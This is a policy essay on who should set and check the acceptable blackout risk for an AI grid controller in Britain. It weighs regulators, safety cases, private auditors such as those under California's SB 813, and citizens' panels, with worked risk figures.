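The easiest way to counter regulatory capture is for the regulator to publish its reasons. Ofgem, for example, would state its preferred risk threshold, ε, before it saw the vendor's figures, then explain any later change and identify the submission that prompted it.

Independent modelling costs more, but not much compared with what is at stake. A team of 15 people at £150,000 each would cost £2.25 million a year, less than 0.1% of the £3 billion Britain spends balancing its grid. The team could build a simpler model instead of rebuilding the vendor's, compare the two on past disturbances, and investigate where their results differ. Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding.

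Under sensible funding rules, vendors would pay into a common pool and Ofgem would choose the reviewers. A vendor then couldn't pick a sympathetic reviewer or stop paying a critical one. Reviewers would disclose their investments and recent employers, and wait perhaps a year before working for a company they had reviewed.

An open certificate would include the specification, ε, the period, the number of systems, every major assumption and the program that checks the proof. If some details would expose the grid's weak points, Ofgem could show them only to vetted reviewers, including some nominated by consumer groups, and publish a description of what it withheld.

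A right of challenge would let anyone submit an event that the world model omits, such as a storm that cuts communications and power lines together. Ofgem would have to answer within a fixed time, either by showing that the model covers the event or by having the vendor add it and rerun the proof. Rivals might file weak challenges to delay a competitor, so the controller could keep running during the review unless Ofgem found an immediate danger. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home could do little with this right without free technical help, because the vendor's engineers would be defending the model.

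## Dividing the decision among several bodies

The decision involves questions of fact, such as whether a storm can cut communications and power lines together, and questions of value, such as how many blackouts people should tolerate. An old argument in the philosophy of science explains why dividing the decision is not as simple as having engineers settle the facts and the public settle the values.

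### Deciding how much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

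Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found the same problem at earlier stages of research. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which rats had tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours risks a false alarm, and leaving them out risks missing a danger.

Engineers who test a world model of the electricity grid face this choice too. Suppose the model predicts a range of outcomes for each of 200 disturbances in a year. A good model's ranges miss the real outcome 5% of the time, and a bad model's miss it 10% of the time. Someone must decide how many misses disqualify a model:

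| Misses that disqualify a model | Chance of rejecting a good model | Chance of accepting a bad model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 | 4% | 14% |
| More than 18 | 0.6% | 37% |

The stricter test delays more good controllers, and the looser one lets through more bad models. Statistics can be used to estimate how likely each mistake is, but not to decide which is worse. Waiting for ten years of disturbances would make both mistakes very unlikely, but someone would still have to decide whether the wait is worthwhile.

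In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to act on it. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey can use the same estimate of the probability that a vaccine is contaminated but demand different levels of safety.

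A quantitative guarantee comes close to what Jeffrey wanted. The certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation rather than a judgment that the controller is safe, so Ofgem and the owner of a small factory network could apply different thresholds to the same result. Engineers could also give Ofgem the table above and let it choose the cut-off.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports it. Jeffrey disagreed, but Rudner's point matters in practice here because someone has to choose the verifier's inputs. Suppose the grid has had three severe simultaneous failures in 60 years. The obvious estimate is one every 20 years. An engineer who wanted 95% confidence of not underestimating the rate would enter one every 7.7 years. For 99% confidence, the engineer would enter one every 6 years.

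The engineers could run the verifier with all three values and report every result. But a model with 100 such inputs would have too many combinations for anyone to examine, so the engineers must choose most of the values themselves. A guarantee therefore only partly meets Jeffrey's standard. Engineers can give Ofgem the final probability and the few assumptions that change it most, but the model will still contain many of their small judgements about caution.

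### What formal methods cannot settle

The specification raises a different difficulty, because people may not agree on what "safe" means. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot resolve this vagueness. It distinguishes uncertainty about a norm, which a system could reduce by learning more about people's preferences, from indeterminacy, where there is no agreed standard to learn.

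For a power grid, researchers could find out how much households would pay to avoid an hour without electricity. But they may find no settled view on whether a controller is safe if it prevents national blackouts by cutting off one district every winter. Dobbe and colleagues use the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which neither option is better overall although the choice matters a great deal. Their paper treats such a choice as political when several groups must make it together.

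Dobbe and colleagues also draw on systems engineering, which treats safety as a result of how machines, people and organisations interact. For example, if the controller made power cuts rare, households might buy fewer backup batteries, and each remaining cut would then do more harm. The controller could still formally satisfy its original specification. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want affected people to have ways of giving feedback during development and after deployment.

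Formal specifications are still useful despite this argument, because engineers must replace "keep the lights on" with an exact condition that critics can dispute. Ofgem could ask for certificates against several specifications, such as one for frequency, one for the length of power cuts and one for hospitals. People would not need to agree on which one defined safety if a controller met them all, and they would at least know what they disagreed about if it met only some.

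### Four designs for splitting the work

Legislators, regulators, developers and private auditors can share these judgements in several ways. The table applies four designs to the grid controller. The last is California's new law on AI auditors, and the answers assume that no other regulation applies.

| Design | Who fixes ε | Who approves the world model | Who answers for a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
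| Legislature and regulator | The regulator, within the legislature's principle | The regulator | Voters can remove legislators, and courts can overturn unlawful decisions by the regulator |
| Safety case | The regulator, as a goal, though the developer may propose a figure | The regulator, after hearing the developer's argument | The regulator can stop the developer operating, and people it harms can sue |
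| Regulatory market | The government, as a required outcome | A licensed private regulator | Voters can remove the government, which can revoke the private regulator's licence |
| California's law | Nobody, so the developer by default | An auditor, if the developer hires one | People harmed can sue the developer, and the state can end the auditor's designation |

**Legislature and regulator.** The legislature can set a principle and leave the regulator to choose the number. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does roughly this, although it leaves the details to ministers. The weakness is that very different numbers can fit the same principle. If Parliament said that a controller must not add materially to the risk of blackouts, Ofgem could set the limit at 0.38 violations per million hours, which is a tenth of today's rate, or at 0.038, which is a hundredth. Parliament could prevent this by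 writing a ceiling into the law and letting Ofgem set a stricter limit.

Public bodies can set a performance bar at the same time. China's government-backed standards committee requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse, and no more than 5% of those they should answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) says these rules give clear guidance for compliance, but that their effect on quality and cost is unknown.

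Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces their spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion, to railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. The reasoning was that regulators can set goals, but developers and operators know best how to reach them, especially where technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

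The grid controller's certificate would support only one branch of the argument. The vendor would also have to argue that the world model was good enough, that the backup would work and that control-room staff could intervene in time. Habli and colleagues would add an ethical branch on how affected people or their representatives came to accept the trade-offs.

There is little evidence that safety cases make industries safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that organisations adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, and that safety cases can become mere paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. A regulator also has to be able to reject a safety case. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University cites research by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argue that companies lack independence, have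 relatively little normative expertise and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them. According to the essay, developers' knowledge is necessary but not sufficient.

**Regulatory markets.** Hadfield and Clark propose a market for AI regulation because governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, and industry standards bodies lack a democratic mandate to make value judgements. The government would set the required outcomes, and companies would have to buy regulation from private regulators that it licenses. These regulators would compete for customers and develop their own methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), explains that regulators that failed the government's tests could lose their licences. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.

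The design fits frequent, measurable harms such as fraud, but it fits rare disasters badly because the government cannot tell whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome. Suppose the limit ε is one violation in 2.6 million hours and a private regulator oversees ten grids. Even with no blackouts, it would take about 90 years to show with 95% confidence that its customers met the limit. The government could instead judge private regulators on how well the world models they approve predict ordinary disturbances, which happen often. But it would then need its own experts on world models, and the shortage of such experts was a reason for creating the market.

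Competition can also weaken the rules. *A new model for regulating AI*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, reports that the proposal's creators acknowledge that a field with few companies may not support enough private regulators, and that a private regulator has an interest in keeping its customers' business. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same idea, has private bodies develop the technical standards and evaluations for an "elevated standard of care". If the government left the outcome vague, such a body could end up choosing ε for its own customers.

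**Independent verification organisations.** Several US states have considered recognising private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), as competent to assess AI risks. California's law, SB 813, changed greatly in the legislature. A 2025 draft would have let private bodies certify AI models and made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

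By June 2026 the bill proposed a public commission instead. The commission's standards would have covered whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, the people affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft, records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI.

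The final law, signed on 9 September and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the test of appropriate risk. A state agency must set criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028, but applicants propose their own metrics and methods, and developers don't have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A grid vendor could therefore obtain a favourable audit even if no one had decided how many blackouts are acceptable.

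Other states have chosen different mixtures:

- Illinois requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law, under which developers write their own safety frameworks, so a developer with a loose threshold could still pass.
- Connecticut has a pilot with up to five approved IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
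- Virginia ordered a study, due in November 2026, of whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) require it to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. California forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who disappoints a customer can still lose the next contract. The article proposes requiring liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. This is a good reason to have an insurer examine the world model, but a weaker reason to let the insurer choose ε, because premiums reflect the damages a court might award, and households may care about losses that no court would compensate.

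### What a citizens' assembly should decide

None of these designs requires anyone to ask the public how much risk it will accept. A citizens' assembly could handle that question well, because it calls for reflection on shared purposes rather than a quick technical answer. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, for example, turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while debating who should bear the burdens.

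An assembly would be poorly suited to diagnosing a fault in the controller. Engineers may have only minutes or hours to find the fault, while an assembly takes weeks to convene. Its members would also need specialised knowledge, and showing them every weak point in the grid could help an attacker.

In an emergency, operators must act at once, but an assembly can help decide beforehand what they may do. It might let them disconnect the controller without permission and cut off factories before homes, but forbid them to cut off a hospital to save money. Afterward, an assembly could use an independent investigation to judge whether the operators had kept within those limits. This assembly should have new members, because the original ones would be judging the results of their own rules.

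### An allocation for the grid controller

The allocation below is one way to combine these strengths in Britain. It leaves value judgements to people who live with the consequences and prevents the vendor from approving its own assumptions.

| Choice | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Parliament lists the interests to protect, a citizens' panel advises on their weight, and Ofgem approves the formal specification | Small groups, such as people on ventilators, need legal protection that a majority cannot remove |
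| Tolerated violation probability (ε) | The panel, below a ceiling set by Parliament, unless Ofgem departs from its figure on grounds published in advance | Households bear most of the harm |
| Period and number of systems | Ofgem | A vendor could choose units that make the risk look smaller |
| Contents of the world model | The vendor proposes, independent modellers challenge, and Ofgem approves | The vendor knows the most but gains from omissions |
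| Confidence required in the world model | Ofgem, after the modellers report the chance of each kind of mistake | The cut-off weighs delay against danger |
| Baseline | Ofgem, using NESO's data | NESO knows the present system best but would be judging its own performance |
| Performance bar | Ofgem, together with ε, after the panel has compared packages of risk and cost | Two separately chosen numbers can rule out every controller |

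A standards committee would decide how to run the tests and format the certificate. Voters could remove the MPs who set the ceiling, and a court could overturn an unlawful decision by Ofgem. The vendor would carry insurance and be liable for damage. No one could sue the panel's members or vote them out, which is a reason to leave the final legal decision with Ofgem.

In an example with invented figures, parliament might set the ceiling at a tenth of today's rate of severe frequency falls, or 0.38 violations per million hours. The panel might then consider the costs and choose 0.2, about one violation in 570 years.

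The panel is concerned with all real blackouts, including those the world model fails to predict. Ofgem therefore allows 0.05 per million hours for the risk calculated in the proof and reserves 0.15 for errors in the model. The independent modellers estimate a 1% chance each year that a model error will cause a violation, which equals 1.14 per million hours, more than seven times the 0.15 reserved for such errors.

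Ofgem could refuse the controller or limit how much power the controller may redirect at once. If the limit stopped nine out of ten model errors from causing a violation, their contribution would fall to 0.11, and the total would be at most 0.16. If the limit also cut the yearly saving from £80 million to £60 million, the controller would still meet a performance bar of £50 million.

### When the bodies disagree

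The law should specify in advance what happens in each kind of dispute. If Ofgem rejects the panel's ε on a ground it did not publish beforehand, the panel's figure should stand. A minister who wants a looser ceiling should have to ask Parliament, and should have no power to order the approval of a particular product. If no controller meets both ε and the performance bar, the present control room should continue, so that the vendor gains nothing by stalling.

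Technical disputes also need a default rule. Suppose the vendor calculates a risk of 0.03 violations per million hours, while the independent modellers calculate 0.09 because they expect tired staff to miss more alarms. Only the vendor's figure is within the 0.05 allowance. Under a cautious rule, the higher figure would apply until staff had been tested on realistic alarms in a simulator. Each month of delay would cost about £5 million in lost savings, so Ofgem should set a deadline for the test.

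The cautious rule treats an unnecessary delay as less serious than an unexpected blackout. This is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described, which is a good reason for Parliament to choose the rule instead of leaving it to the modellers.

### What should reopen the number

An accident, a failed check of the world model or a better baseline should each start a review, but they raise different questions:

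| Event | Immediate response | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| The controller causes a severe fall in frequency | Switch to the backup | The world model first, then ε if people now judge the harm differently |
| The world model fails its yearly check | Restrict the controller or switch to the backup | The model and the certificate, but not ε unless costs or risks have changed substantially |
| The existing system improves, or a safer rival appears | None, if the controller still meets its limit | The ceiling and the performance bar |

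A single accident can be strong evidence. Suppose that Ofgem thought there was a 5% chance that the controller's real rate was 20 violations per million hours, and a 95% chance that it was 0.2. At the higher rate, the chance of at least one violation in five years is 58%. At the lower rate it is 0.9%. If a violation happens in that time, the probability that the controller is the dangerous kind rises from 5% to

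(0.05 × 0.58) ÷ (0.05 × 0.58 + 0.95 × 0.009) ≈ 78%

Ofgem should therefore suspend the controller first, then investigate, and reconvene the panel only once it has the findings. People who have just sat through a blackout may choose a limit they would later reconsider, and the accident may have a cause unrelated to ε, such as an update the certificate didn't cover.

For the yearly check, Ofgem has to fix the cut-off before it sees the results. It could use two cut-offs, restricting the controller above 15 misses in 200 and suspending it above 18.

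A controller can stop being acceptable when the baseline improves. If improvements to the control room halved today's rate of severe falls to 1.9 per million hours, a ceiling of one-tenth of that rate would drop to 0.19, just below the panel's figure of 0.2. Ofgem could give existing controllers two or three years to comply, so that vendors don't face a sudden ban over a small difference.

The ceiling should not loosen automatically when the estimated baseline gets worse, because an estimate can change while the grid stays the same, as in NESO's 2025 revision. If Ofgem reconvened the panel, its members could keep the old limit. Vendors should need new evidence to request a looser limit. Otherwise, they could ask every year until they met a sympathetic official. A fixed review every five years would catch gradual changes that none of the three events reveals.

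### When two countries choose different limits

The allocation assumes that one country controls the risk to its own households. That fails when countries share a grid, as Spain and Portugal do, because a collapse that starts in one can black out both. Suppose each country has its own controller, the two fail independently, and either can bring down the whole grid:

| Northern limit (violations per million hours) | Southern limit | Risk to households in both countries |
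|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The northern panel set a limit of 0.1, but northern households face 21 times that risk. Making the northern limit ten times stricter would cost money and barely reduce that risk. Northern voters cannot remove the southern ministers responsible, and the southern panel may never have heard from a northern household. The northern certificate may also be misleading if its world model assumes that the neighbouring grid is as reliable as the northern one.

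Hadfield and Clark propose "mutual recognition", under which one country accepts tests that a private regulator in another country has done against a common standard. This can save a vendor from repeating tests. But if the northern country also accepted the looser southern limit, vendors could seek approval in the south and sell in both countries, raising the shared risk to 4 violations per million hours.

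The countries need a joint limit for the grid, a way to divide it between their controllers, and a default in case talks fail. If the default lets each country apply its own limit, the southern government has little reason to compromise. If the default applies the stricter limit to any controller that can black out both countries, the southern government has a reason to negotiate, but the northern one could demand an extremely low ε that would burden its neighbour. Each country could also install equipment that separates the grids in an emergency, which would reduce the shared risk but leave each with less help from its neighbour when a power station fails.
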